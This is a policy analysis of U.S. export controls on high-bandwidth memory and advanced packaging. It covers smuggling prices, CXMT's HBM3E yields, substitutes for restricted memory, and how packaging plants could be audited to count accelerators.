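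In November 2026 The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* described a steep rise in the price of HBM in China. According to the summary in *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says* (Stan, 2026), a broker in Shenzhen said that a single unit of HBM3E cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Huawei had reportedly told some customers that its next flagship accelerator would mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and had asked some of them to find the memory themselves.

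The report relies on unnamed dealers and documents no shipment volumes or seizures. Samsung and SK Hynix said they comply with the export rules, and SK Hynix said it had not supplied Huawei since 2020.

If the price is accurate, it shows that buyers in China could not get as much HBM3E as they wanted at the old price, and that evasion has become expensive. The 96-gigabyte version of the Ascend 950DT needs four stacks, which would cost $16,000 at the reported price. Epoch AI had assumed that a complete 950DT would sell for about $20,000. Export controls can therefore make each accelerator much more expensive even when some buyers evade them.

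The price is much weaker evidence of how much memory is getting through. A unit might cost $4,000 because very little memory reaches China, or because a lot does but demand is even larger. The cause of the price increase is also uncertain, because over the same year the stockpile was shrinking, Chinese demand for accelerators was growing, and memory was scarce everywhere.

Comparing prices inside and outside China at the same time would remove the effect of the worldwide shortage. AsiaAI.FYI's *China's AI Chip Price Surge* (2026), a short digest of a Taiwanese news story, reported in September that Chinese companies were paying several times what international buyers paid. A rough calculation gives a similar result. At Epoch AI's price of $15 per gigabyte, a 24-gigabyte stack costs $360 and a 36-gigabyte stack costs $540, so the Chinese buyer, at $4,000, would be paying seven to eleven times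 as much. But Epoch AI calls its price "very conservative", so the real premium may be smaller.

A fall in the price would be just as hard to interpret, since it could mean more smuggling, more Chinese production or less demand. Taking accelerators apart would give more conclusive evidence. When investigators took apart a 910C, they found memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, but Huawei could have bought it before the ban. The stockpile consisted largely of HBM2E, an older generation, so Korean HBM3E in a new Huawei accelerator would be much stronger evidence of a leak, though a single teardown couldn't show how large the leak was.

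### Proposed repairs

The most direct fix would be to classify a package by its memory as well as its processor, so that the memory control would still apply after the two are packaged together. American rules on finished chips already take memory speed into account, so exporters would not need to learn a new measurement. But it would be hard to set a limit that neither restricts harmless products nor leaves a lot of memory uncontrolled. The first product to use HBM, in 2015, was an AMD graphics chip for video games, and BIS acknowledged in the 2024 rule that some HBM ends up in consumer electronics. The change would also do little about exporters who lie about what they are shipping.

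Rewards for whistleblowers could help expose deliberate violations, because employees of packaging companies and distributors may know things that don't appear on customs forms. In April 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would use the penalties from export violations to pay the people who expose them.

Some evidence suggests that exposing smuggling works. SemiAnalysis, where Patel and colleagues work, reported one suspected smuggling channel privately in January 2025 and later in public. When the revenue of the companies involved returned to normal, it judged that the channel had closed. But SemiAnalysis was assessing its own success, and the trade could have moved elsewhere. Rewards funded by penalties also depend on the government's ability to collect those penalties, which is doubtful when a violator has no assets in the United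 States or an allied country.

More enforcement staff would make the other fixes more useful. In February 2026 AI Frontiers urged Congress to give BIS the $303 million that the president had requested, an increase of 60%, or a little over $110 million. By comparison, the memory that Chinese companies bought in the final month before the ban was probably worth more than $1 billion.

Extra inspectors could enforce controls on memory more effectively than controls on finished chips, because they could start with three manufacturers and follow the stacks to the packaging plants. BIS could also extend the count that its license exception requires to more kinds of shipments. It would then have a record of how many stacks entered each plant and how many left in finished products, although each additional distributor would make the record harder to check.

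How much smuggling a government can tolerate depends on what it wants the control to achieve. Epoch AI considered an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese factories. Huawei's output would rise from the equivalent of just under 1 million NVIDIA H100s to about 11 million, still only 11% of NVIDIA's output. A control meant to preserve the American lead in total computing power can therefore succeed despite heavy smuggling. But training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of accelerators, so a control meant to keep China from training one would have to stop much smaller flows. Even the 80,000 accelerators that Epoch AI attributes to smuggled memory in 2026 might be enough to train such a model.

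### Foreign accelerators contain the same memory

Each H200 that the United States has licensed for sale to China includes 141 gigabytes of HBM3E memory. The 13 million stockpiled stacks held about 16 gigabytes each, or 208 million gigabytes in total. About 1.5 million H200s would contain the same amount of memory, and it would be faster. If the United States aims to limit the total computing power available to Chinese AI developers, large sales of H200s would undo much of what the memory control achieves.

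The two policies are easier to reconcile if the aim is to hold back Chinese chipmakers. The Trump administration allowed H200 sales partly in the hope that Chinese companies with access to American chips would not buy Huawei's. AI Frontiers, which criticizes the gaps in the memory rule, argues that this strategy needs strong HBM controls, because a well-supplied Huawei could offer customers an alternative. Selling complete accelerators also leaves the United States with more control over future supply, because it can refuse to license the next shipment of H200s. Memory sold separately would instead help Huawei establish its own products and win customers who might keep buying from it.

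But accelerators already delivered will keep working after the licenses stop. An annual limit on the total memory bandwidth sold to China, counting both loose stacks and complete accelerators, would let officials decide explicitly how much computing power to supply in return for keeping Chinese customers dependent on American chips.

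## How fast restricted memory can be replaced

A ban on memory sales works only until the target's own factories can make a good enough substitute. In China, that depends mostly on ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. HBM is made from DRAM dies, so CXMT already knew part of the process when the American ban began.

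### What a new HBM maker has to learn

DRAM stores each bit as an electric charge on thin layers that line a narrow hole. The hole is 40 to 60 times as deep as it is wide, which provides enough surface to hold the charge. Manufacturers shrink these cells with each generation. *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria, 2025) placed CXMT three generations behind the leaders, with technology good enough for HBM3 but not for the newest memory. CXMT could probably advance two more generations with its current lithography machines, as Micron did.

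The next task is to etch holes through each die and fill them with metal, so that the dies in a stack can exchange data. The United States controls exports of the etching tools for the storage cells and these vertical connections. Two Chinese companies, AMEC and Naura, sell alternatives. The vertical connections are 3 to 5 micrometers wide, and AMEC advertises a tool that can make them as narrow as 1 micrometer. Zakaria therefore doesn't expect etching or deposition (laying down thin films) to hold CXMT back.

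That conclusion relies heavily on advertised specifications. By Zakaria's own figures, China supplies only about 15% of its needs in advanced etching and 5–10% in deposition. CXMT still uses equipment from the American firms Applied Materials and Lam Research and from Japan's Tokyo Electron. AI Frontiers cites an analysis according to which CXMT has probably acquired enough tools to make HBM through 2026 or 2027, so the Chinese alternatives may not be fully tested until then.

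Workers then grind the wafers thin, which makes the dies prone to warping, and bond eight or more dies into a stack. Samsung and Micron bond the dies one at a time. SK Hynix heats the whole stack at once and fills the gaps with resin, which is faster and removes heat better. CXMT has reportedly chosen the SK Hynix method, but the Japanese company Namics supplies SK Hynix's resin under an exclusive deal. Developing another resin with a Chinese supplier could take years. Export controls did not cover the bonding machines when Zakaria wrote in late 2025.

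Manufacturers test before and after stacking, because one bad die can ruin a stack. Each stack also needs a base die to route its signals. For HBM4, SK Hynix and Samsung make this die with an advanced logic process that CXMT lacks. CXMT could use a memory process instead, as Micron did, and lose an estimated 10% of the bandwidth.

### The gap over hybrid bonding

Hybrid bonding joins the copper contacts of two dies directly, without the tiny solder bumps that normally connect them, which makes stacks shorter and allows more connections. The American controls of December 2024 did not cover hybrid bonding equipment, and AI Frontiers was still urging the government to restrict it in February 2026. AI Frontiers also proposed controls on the instruments that check the alignment of layers and on plasma dicing tools, which separate dies cleanly.

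SK Hynix expects hybrid bonding to enter volume production with HBM4E or HBM5, according to 王 (2026), in *华为定制HBM方案曝光*, a report from China's National Business Daily. Huawei is already working on it. In February 2027 it is due to present a memory design that bonds five wafers and has 4,096 data wires, twice as many as standard HBM4. With twice the wires, each can run at half the speed:

4,096 wires × 4 gigabits per second = 2,048 wires × 8 gigabits per second ≈ 2 terabytes per second

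A slower interface might let Huawei use a less advanced base die. But a manufacturer that bonds whole wafers cannot remove bad dies before stacking. If 90% of the dies on each of five wafers work, only 59% of the stacks will contain five good dies, even with perfect bonding.

Huawei's design is at the research stage, with no confirmed link to its accelerators. New controls on bonding equipment would come too late to keep the method out of Chinese laboratories, but they could still limit output, because mass production takes many more machines than a demonstration.

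### CXMT's progress from HBM2 to HBM3E

In early 2026 CXMT was making HBM2, a generation that South Korean companies had introduced in 2016, and was reportedly going straight to HBM3. On August 31 The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* described this as "risk production", which means making chips before the process is fully proven. The chip designers Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head were testing the memory and could use it in products in 2027.

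The most detailed account is Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), published on October 28. Two people familiar with the plans put CXMT's yield at 20–30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. One expected limited production to start within two months, so the August output was probably trial runs. One also said the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E. Standard HBM3 provides up to about 820 gigabytes per second per stack, a third less than the fastest standard HBM3E.

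The yield figures come from unnamed sources, and neither CXMT nor SK Hynix has confirmed them. Later articles mostly repeat those from Reuters, so they add no independent support. It is also unclear whether the figures refer to individual dies or finished stacks.

Other evidence supports the broader finding that CXMT's output was small. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron had 50%, 33% and 18% of HBM revenue in the second quarter, according to Counterpoint Research. These rounded shares total 101%, which leaves almost nothing for Chinese manufacturers. In late November, *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) still found no Chinese company making HBM in volume.

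SK Hynix began mass production of HBM3 in 2022 and HBM3E in March 2024. CXMT is therefore more than two years behind if its HBM3E performs as labelled, and more than four if it performs like HBM3. Its rivals are still advancing, and by July 2026 Samsung was selling HBM4 and sending customers samples of HBM4E.

### Who makes Huawei's memory?

In September 2025 Huawei announced two memory products of its own for the Ascend 950 series. HiBL 1.0 is a cheaper product for reading prompts and running recommendation systems. HiZQ 2.0, which is for training and writing replies, holds 144 gigabytes and transfers 4 terabytes per second.

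Huawei calls both types of memory high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but Epoch AI does not count the slower type, used on the 950PR, as HBM. This difference may partly explain how Huawei can ship "its own HBM" when no Chinese factory makes HBM in volume.

Huawei had not disclosed where or how the memory was made, according to TrendForce. A company can design memory and buy the dies from someone else, so you can't tell from the brand who made them. CXMT is one possible supplier. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) relays claims that Huawei operates DRAM factories through a joint venture with SwaySure, a state-controlled memory maker in Shenzhen. Huawei denies this.

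If Huawei does have a hidden supplier, that supplier apparently cannot make enough memory. Huawei has reportedly asked some customers to find Korean memory for its next flagship accelerator, which Stan identifies as the Ascend 960DT. It would have little reason to do that if it had plenty of its own.

### The forecast for 2026

In February 2026 AI Frontiers forecast that Chinese manufacturers would produce about 7 million units of memory that year, mostly HBM3. It assumed eight units per accelerator and that 70% of finished packages would work:

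7 million ÷ 8 × 0.7 ≈ 610,000 accelerators

AI Frontiers rounded this to 600,000. It called the units "dies", but the arithmetic works only if they are stacks. At eight dies to a stack, that many dies would make 875,000 stacks, enough for only about 77,000 accelerators. The earlier SemiAnalysis forecast of about 300,000 accelerators with Chinese HBM also counted stacks. According to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*, that forecast assumed CXMT would make 2 million stacks in 2026.

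Nobody has published a count of the stacks that Chinese companies have made, but Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM allows a rough check of the forecasts. If each stack holds 24 gigabytes, the 96-gigabyte version needs four stacks and a 144-gigabyte version would need six. If 20% of packages fail, Huawei would use 1.2 million to 1.8 million stacks, which is roughly a fifth of AI Frontiers' forecast and close to SemiAnalysis's.

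Even this figure may be too high, since the autumn reports describe little more than samples and trial production. Other Chinese chip designers also used some memory, but Cambricon and T-Head were still testing CXMT's HBM3E. The 7 million forecast was wrong mainly about the number of stacks. Raising the packaging yield from 70% to 80% would increase the result only from about 610,000 accelerators to 700,000.

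### What a low yield costs

Small losses in each layer add up quickly in a tall stack. If each of 12 layers has a 97% chance of being good, 69% of stacks work, but at 90% only 28% do. A modest difference in quality per layer could explain the whole reported gap between SK Hynix and CXMT, though the losses may be concentrated in a few steps.

The number of wafers needed for each good stack is:

wafers per good stack = dies per stack ÷ (dies per wafer × yield)

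In this formula, yield is the share of dies that end up in working stacks. Suppose a wafer holds 480 dies and each stack uses eight. EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments* (2026) reports that CXMT has three main factories that can each process about 100,000 wafers a month, which together is about 3.6 million a year.

| Yield | Good stacks per wafer | Wafers for 1 million stacks | Share of CXMT's yearly wafers needed for 7 million stacks |
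|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 42 | 24,000 | 5% |
| 30% | 18 | 56,000 | 11% |
| 20% | 12 | 83,000 | 16% |

At CXMT's reported yields, each good stack takes between 2.3 and 3.5 times as many wafers as it would at a 70% yield. CXMT still has enough wafers to make millions of stacks, so its output is probably limited by other factors, such as the number of production lines that can make suitable dies and the machines for stacking and testing them. Using wafers for HBM also leaves fewer for ordinary DRAM, whose price rose by an estimated 50% in the last quarter of 2025 alone.

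The American ban raises the price of memory in China, which makes a low yield easier for CXMT to afford. At Epoch AI's price, a 24-gigabyte stack sells for $360 outside China. If a manufacturer with a 70% yield spent all $360 on making each good stack, the same process at a 25% yield would cost about $1,000 per good stack. CXMT's other costs may be higher, but it could discard three-quarters of its output and still charge much less than the $4,000 that smuggled memory reportedly costs.

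A state that wants domestic accelerators can accept losses that a private investor might not, and CXMT also became profitable in 2026. Continued production gives CXMT's engineers the practice they need to raise the yield. Reuters reported that customers had already received a revision meant to improve the memory.

But money cannot remove every delay. Failed stacks take up time on imported machines that CXMT may be unable to replace. A weak stack that passes its tests can fail later and ruin an entire accelerator, and Zakaria identifies HBM as the most common cause of AI chip failures. Chip designers therefore have reason to test a new supplier's memory at length before using it.

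### Designing accelerators around the shortage

A chip designer can also use less HBM, or none. How much this hurts performance depends on the accelerator's workload. A common training method stores about 16 bytes for each of a model's weights, including the data needed to update them. A model with 70 billion weights would need about 1.1 terabytes in training, but 35 gigabytes when running in a low-precision format. Generating replies needs less memory capacity than training but depends more on bandwidth.

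| Substitute | Effect on training | Effect on running models |
|---|---|---|
| Older HBM | More accelerators per model, and more traffic between them | Fewer replies per second from each accelerator |
| Graphics memory | Too little capacity for large models without many more chips | Suited to reading prompts, but slow at writing replies |
| Mobile memory | Ample capacity, but long waits in steps that move a lot of data | Large models fit, but replies are slow |
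| Custom 3D DRAM | Unproven, with limited capacity | Possibly fast, but cost and yield are unknown |
| On-chip memory | Large models need a separate store for their weights | Very fast replies, but large models need many chips |

Older HBM is the easiest substitute for chip designers to adopt. A stack of HBM2E supplies roughly 460 gigabytes per second, so matching the NVIDIA B300's 8 terabytes per second would take about 17 stacks instead of eight. A package has limited room beside the processor, and each extra stack is another part that can fail.

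Graphics and mobile memory do not require stacking chips with vertical connections. A fast graphics memory chip supplies about 128 gigabytes per second, so 16 of them supply about 2 terabytes per second, but together they hold only about 48 gigabytes if each holds 3. Sixteen 16-gigabyte mobile memory packages would hold 256 gigabytes and supply about 1.1 terabytes per second. Huawei's 950PR shows that slower memory can be useful, but an operator who uses 950PRs to read prompts still needs other chips to write replies efficiently.

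Custom 3D DRAM places memory directly on or under the processor, which greatly shortens the wiring between them. *China's CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions* (Sohail, 2026) reports that Chinese companies have made several sample chips and have projects under way with customers, while Samsung and SK Hynix are moving cautiously to protect their existing business. Nobody yet knows whether these designs can match HBM when running AI models. The processor's heat is a problem because hot DRAM loses its charge faster. *Nanya-backed Piecemakers bets edge AI devices will diverge from reliance on HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that PieceMakers, a Taiwanese company, plans to ship similar memory in 2027, but for smaller devices outside data centers.

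On-chip memory removes the dependence on DRAM makers but uses a lot of advanced logic capacity. The American company Cerebras turns an entire wafer into one processor with 44 gigabytes of memory. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. If SMIC used all of them for chips like these, a month's output would hold about 2.6 million gigabytes, the same as the memory in some 20,000 Ascend 910Cs. On-chip memory is much faster than HBM, so a smaller amount can be useful for quick replies, but it could not replace HBM across China's whole AI industry.

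Zakaria also lists high-bandwidth flash, magnetic memory and chips that calculate inside the memory itself, but considers all of them far from adoption.

### Did the controls buy time or create a competitor?

The strongest evidence that the controls bought time comes from accelerators. Four Chinese chip companies, including Huawei and Cambricon, raised prices by 20–50% in 2026 as memory became expensive. The price of Huawei's Ascend 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports that Cambricon's sales also missed expectations as chip supply tightened. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese memory production to grow fast enough for Huawei to catch up with NVIDIA by 2030.

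One argument against the ban is that it gave CXMT customers who might otherwise have bought from South Korea. The ban made CXMT's slower, more expensive memory worth testing, and orders from Huawei or Alibaba could pay for the improvements it needs. CXMT also went from HBM2 to samples of HBM3E within the year, so its technical gap narrowed while the controls were in force.

Neither account explains everything that happened. CXMT began developing HBM3E as early as 2024, when the sales ban was still being prepared or had only just been announced, and its profits owe much to the worldwide shortage of ordinary DRAM. Meanwhile, some of the Chinese delay would have happened anyway, because even Samsung struggled to make HBM good enough for NVIDIA.

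Much of the disagreement comes from treating bans on HBM sales and restrictions on chipmaking tools as the same kind of control. A ban on HBM sales makes accelerators scarcer and gives Chinese memory makers a protected market. Tool restrictions slow those manufacturers down, but had large gaps. CXMT stockpiled equipment and could buy bonding machines freely. As of February 2026 it was not on the Entity List, which AI Frontiers attributes to Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron.

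Huawei's stockpile of foreign HBM will likely run out in 2026, and CXMT hopes to expand production in 2027, so the worst of the shortage may last only a year or two. China would lack the best memory for longer, since Zakaria expects CXMT to have serious trouble from HBM4E onward. A government that wants to prolong the shortage of ordinary HBM would have to restrict the remaining tools before CXMT buys enough of them for mass production.

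## Counting and restricting accelerators at the packaging step

A memory stack, whether from SK Hynix or CXMT, is of little use to an AI developer until a packaging plant joins it to a processor. Both parts therefore pass through the same few plants, where an inspector can count them.

### How a package comes together

CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate", which is also the order of assembly. TSMC makes a wafer of interposers, places tested logic dies and memory stacks on it, and connects them through thousands of tiny solder bumps. It fills the gaps with resin and cuts the wafer into units. It then mounts each unit on a substrate and runs final tests.

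*谁在抢CoWoS？*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, explains that CoWoS comes in three versions. CoWoS-S uses a full sheet of silicon as the interposer. CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with thin layers of wiring, and CoWoS-L adds small silicon bridges only where the wiring has to be densest. Full silicon sheets become hard to make as packages grow, so the largest accelerators now use CoWoS-L.

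Before packaging, an inspector sees only parts. A large logic die could be for a server processor or a network switch, and its performance is hard to judge from the outside. Two modest dies can also be combined into one powerful accelerator. Once a plant puts large logic dies and several HBM stacks on one interposer, the result is almost certainly an accelerator.

Not every CoWoS package is an accelerator. NVIDIA uses CoWoS-R for its Vera central processors, which are expected to need more than 100,000 wafers of capacity, and CoWoS-S for network switch chips. Counting only wafers would therefore overestimate the number of accelerators, so the record has to show what each package contains. Counting by HBM would miss some AI processors, such as Cerebras's wafer-sized chip and Huawei's 950PR.

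### Balancing parts against packages

The basic method works like a warehouse audit. The plant records the logic dies and memory stacks it receives, the packages it ships and the scrap it destroys. An inspector then checks whether the totals agree. Scher and Thiergart propose inventory audits of this kind for chip factories, along with cameras, employee interviews and documents that track components from one company to the next.

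Suppose each accelerator has two logic dies and eight memory stacks. In one quarter, a plant ships 96,500 packages and scraps 2,000:

| | Logic dies | Memory stacks |
|---|---|---|
| In stock at the start | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Received | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| Shipped in packages | 193,000 | 772,000 |
| Scrapped | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| In stock at the end | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| **Missing** | **3,000** | **12,000** |

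The missing parts would make exactly 1,500 accelerators. If only dies were missing, a counting error or a theft of loose dies would be the more likely explanation. The two counts also come from different companies, because the memory makers record their own shipments. A plant that wanted to hide the diversion would have to falsify both.

The easiest way to hide it is to claim that the missing packages failed. The plant would report 3,500 scrapped packages instead of 2,000, which lowers its yield from 98% to 96.5%. If the inspector can't examine the scrap, the question becomes whether 96.5% is believable. The most the plant can hide is:

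hidden packages = packages started × (true yield − lowest believable yield)

If a plant starts 100,000 packages with a true yield of 98%, and the inspector would accept any yield down to 96%, the plant can hide 2,000 good packages. It can do this because the inspector doesn't know the true yield. Chance variation is much smaller. If failures were independent, the number of bad packages would typically vary by only about 44 from one quarter to the next.

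Outsiders disagree about packaging yield even at TSMC. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, put it above 98% in May. In August, AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC Packaging Yields Give Intel a Chance* (2026), a digest of trade news, reported yield problems serious enough to delay shipments. The digest is a weak source, but an inspector with only public reports could not rule out an error of a few percentage points either way in the yield estimate.

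A plant that starts 5 million packages a year could hide 50,000 accelerators, enough to train a frontier model, if inspectors were unsure of its yield by one percentage point. A less experienced plant could hide as many with a fifth of the volume if it started 1 million packages at a true yield of 80% and the inspector would accept a claim of 75%.

The remedy is to make the plant keep its scrap until an inspector has counted it. The inspector then doesn't need to know the yield, because every die and stack must be in a shipped package, in storage or in the scrap bin. The inspector would still need to test a sample of the scrap, since a plant could fill the bin with dummies and sell the working parts. Chip designers may object because a failed package reveals almost as much about a design as a working one.

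American law already requires such a count for some of the older memory that can go to China without a license. But if the packager is from a partner country, the Bureau of Industry and Security accepts the packager's written confirmation that it packaged the memory and sent it to the right designer. This is easier than a count, but it relies on the packager's honesty.

### How nuclear inspectors handle the same problem

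The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, uses the same kind of balance and calls the gap "material unaccounted for". The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount at which a bomb becomes possible. If a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year and can measure the flow only to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, ten times that amount. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals.

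Accelerators should be easier to account for than plutonium. In a reprocessing plant, plutonium is dissolved in liquid and some of it sticks to the pipes, so operators must estimate the quantity from samples. Dies and stacks can be counted one by one, and a manufacturer can give each a serial number so that an inspector can tell which units are missing as well as how many.

Hardware verification can borrow from nuclear practice. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) identifies the IAEA's tamper-evident seals as the most significant precedent for detailed hardware inspections. If a memory maker sealed each crate of memory stacks, the packaging plant could check the seal on arrival, and nobody would have to recount the stacks at every stop.

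An accelerator inspector can also tolerate larger losses than a nuclear inspector. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a hypothetical agreement under which governments would report the location and identifier of every advanced AI chip. Verification would be designed to detect large numbers of chips at undeclared sites, so a few missing chips would not matter. Missing chips also become less of a concern over time because accelerators are outdated within years, unlike stolen plutonium, which remains dangerous for millennia.

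Counting new accelerators at packaging plants cannot locate the ones that already exist. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI data on 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Researchers could trace 15.7 million of these to the company that owns them and another 1.1 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.4 million or so have smaller or unknown owners.

### The rule that makes packagers vouch for chips

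In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei accelerator and found a logic die made by TSMC. American rules had barred TSMC from making Huawei's designs since 2020. TSMC had made matching dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and stopped supplying it. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei. CSIS later reported government officials' estimate that TSMC had made more than 2 million such dies and that Huawei had obtained them all. An Ascend 910C uses two dies, so 2 million would be enough for about a million of them.

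A foundry makes chips that other companies design, and it may never learn what products its dies go into. Three months after the discovery, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that the risk of designers misrepresenting their chips was "not hypothetical". It described how a customer could order a die just below the warning level and have another company package it into something more powerful. In the same month, BIS added 16 organizations, including Sophgo, to the Entity List.

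The rule reverses the burden of proof. When a foundry or packaging company exports a logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometer process or anything more advanced, it must presume that the chip is a restricted data-center accelerator. It can overcome the presumption in three ways:

- A designer that BIS has approved, or that qualifies as "authorized", attests that the chip's performance is below the restricted level.
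- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted countries, and attests to its transistor count and memory content.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved does the packaging and makes the same attestation.

The basic limit for the foundry and the packager is 30 billion transistors in the finished package. They can estimate the count by multiplying each die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit in a square millimeter. If a process fits 100 million transistors per square millimeter, a 200-square-millimeter die counts as 20 billion and passes. A package with two of these dies counts as 40 billion and fails, but a foundry that saw only single dies would not discover this.

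From 2027, the transistor limit depends on whether a package contains HBM. The limit for packages without HBM rises to 35 billion transistors that year and to 40 billion from 2029, with no separate figure for 2028. The limit for packages with HBM stays at 30 billion. Some older accelerators still fall below that, such as NVIDIA's V100 from 2017, which has HBM and about 21 billion transistors.

BIS chose these measures because companies can check them. A foundry knows which process it used, and a packager knows how many dies it put in the package. Performance is harder to check because contracts may bar the foundry from studying a customer's design file, and the foundry may not be able to determine performance from the file anyway. Earlier guidance had told foundries to be suspicious of chips with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but BIS found that chips with fewer transistors could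 also exceed the performance limits.

The approved list started with 33 designers and 24 packaging companies, including TSMC, ASE, Amkor, Intel and Samsung. Companies headquartered in China cannot join, because BIS expects they would face pressure to give foundries false information. Applicants must agree to on-site reviews, according to a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators*.

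The weakest part is the category of authorized designers, because a shell company that hid its Chinese owner well enough could qualify. A designer from Taiwan or a partner country qualifies without prior vetting by BIS if it has no parent company in China or another restricted country and gives the foundry information about itself. The foundry checks this information and reports it to BIS every quarter.

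The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had planned to tighten this category from April 2026 by requiring designers to apply for approval. Its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed the change to December 31, partly to give officials more time to process applications. From then on, a designer will keep authorized status for only 180 days after applying. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at BIS, told S&P Global that the extension preserves the status quo for designers from allied countries.

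There is little public evidence of how well companies have complied. The foundries' quarterly reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many false claims the rule has exposed or deterred. The clearest sign of an effect came in November 2026, when TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers. Morales (2026) linked the pause to new BIS controls on chips made with 16- and 14-nanometer processes, which require designers to prove that their chips comply. The affected products could include chips for phones, televisions and cars. Because the rule is based on the manufacturing process, it covers many chips that have nothing to do with AI, and foundries and their ordinary customers bear the cost of clearing them.

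### How concentrated is packaging?

TSMC's estimated 90% share of advanced packaging looks smaller if similar processes count as competitors. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, forecast in 2025 that "CoWoS-like" packaging would make up 28% of a combined 1.3 million wafers in 2026. If other companies did all of that packaging, TSMC's share would be 72%, and the concentration score would fall from 8,100 to above 5,200. DIGITIMES also wrongly considered a shortage unlikely in 2026. In July, TSMC's chief executive called capacity "extremely tight", according to Wang (2026), in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*.

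TSMC has responded by expanding its packaging capacity quickly. TrendForce cites industry estimates of up to 130,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026, about twice the capacity of a year earlier. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports market talk of a further increase. Packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, whereas a leading-edge logic factory usually takes years to build and equip.

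Morgan Stanley expects major customers to need about 2.68 million CoWoS wafers in 2027, according to 华尔街见闻. Even at 200,000 wafers a month, TSMC could process only 2.4 million a year. The possible shortfall gives customers a reason to look for other packaging suppliers.

Much of the overflow goes to TSMC's subcontractors. ASE, the largest, was expected to reach 20,000–25,000 wafers a month. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, reports that TSMC's outsourcing to ASE consists mainly of testing dies and mounting finished interposers on substrates, but expects ASE to do more complete packaging. DIGITIMES's *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27* lists Amkor and UMC among the other companies that are expanding. An inspector would therefore have to follow a single accelerator through two or three companies, and each handover could introduce a discrepancy.

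Intel offers a more independent alternative called EMIB, which embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate and so doesn't need a large interposer. Google has reportedly chosen a version called EMIB-T for its ninth-generation AI chip (Shilov, 2026, *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction*). Samsung has a competing process called I-Cube. But TrendForce expects CoWoS-L to remain the main choice for AI chips until 2028 because it is more mature and has better yields (蘇, 2026, *台積CoWoS-L產能吃緊 Intel EMIB-T能否搶走AI封裝訂單？*).

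China has its own packagers, including JCET, which is trying to catch up with the leaders, and SJ Semiconductor, which has been expanding its capacity for CoWoS-like packaging. Neither company's share of the world market is clear, but Huawei made about 800,000 accelerators in 2025 without access to TSMC's packaging, which is better evidence of what Chinese packagers can do. If Epoch AI is right, about 20% of Huawei's packages fail, which is wasteful but leaves most of them usable.

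### Substrates and glass cloth

Some packaging materials come from fewer companies than packaging itself does. The insulating layers of most high-end substrates consist of a resin film called ABF, developed by the Japanese food company Ajinomoto. Ajinomoto makes nearly all such film, but Sekisui Chemical sells a competing one, so The Machine Behind AI's *Advanced Packaging* exaggerates slightly when it lists Ajinomoto as the only manufacturer.

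The business of turning the film into substrates is much less concentrated. The same source gives the five largest companies' shares as 22%, 19%, 16%, 14% and 12%. These shares give a concentration score of about 1,440, which would rise to only about 1,730 if one company had all the rest. The five companies are in Taiwan, Japan and Austria, and several Chinese companies are entering the market.

The rigid core of a substrate also contains cloth woven from glass that hardly expands when heated. Without it, a large package would warp and break its connections. Another Japanese company, Nitto Boseki, makes most of the highest grade, and AI demand has made it scarce. Taiwanese and Chinese glass makers are trying to produce substitutes.

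Judging only by how concentrated supply is, Japan could do more damage by withholding film or cloth than Taiwan could by withholding packaging. But ABF also goes into the processors of ordinary computers and servers, so cutting off a country's supply would affect far more than AI. A buyer could also stockpile some, although the resin film has a limited shelf life.

Film and cloth are not much help in counting accelerators, because a roll of either can become many different products and the amount in each package depends on the substrate's size and number of layers. Finished substrates are more useful because each accelerator needs one made for its design. An inspector could compare substrate deliveries with packages shipped, which would provide a third count from another company.

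### Why packaging suits verification better than denial

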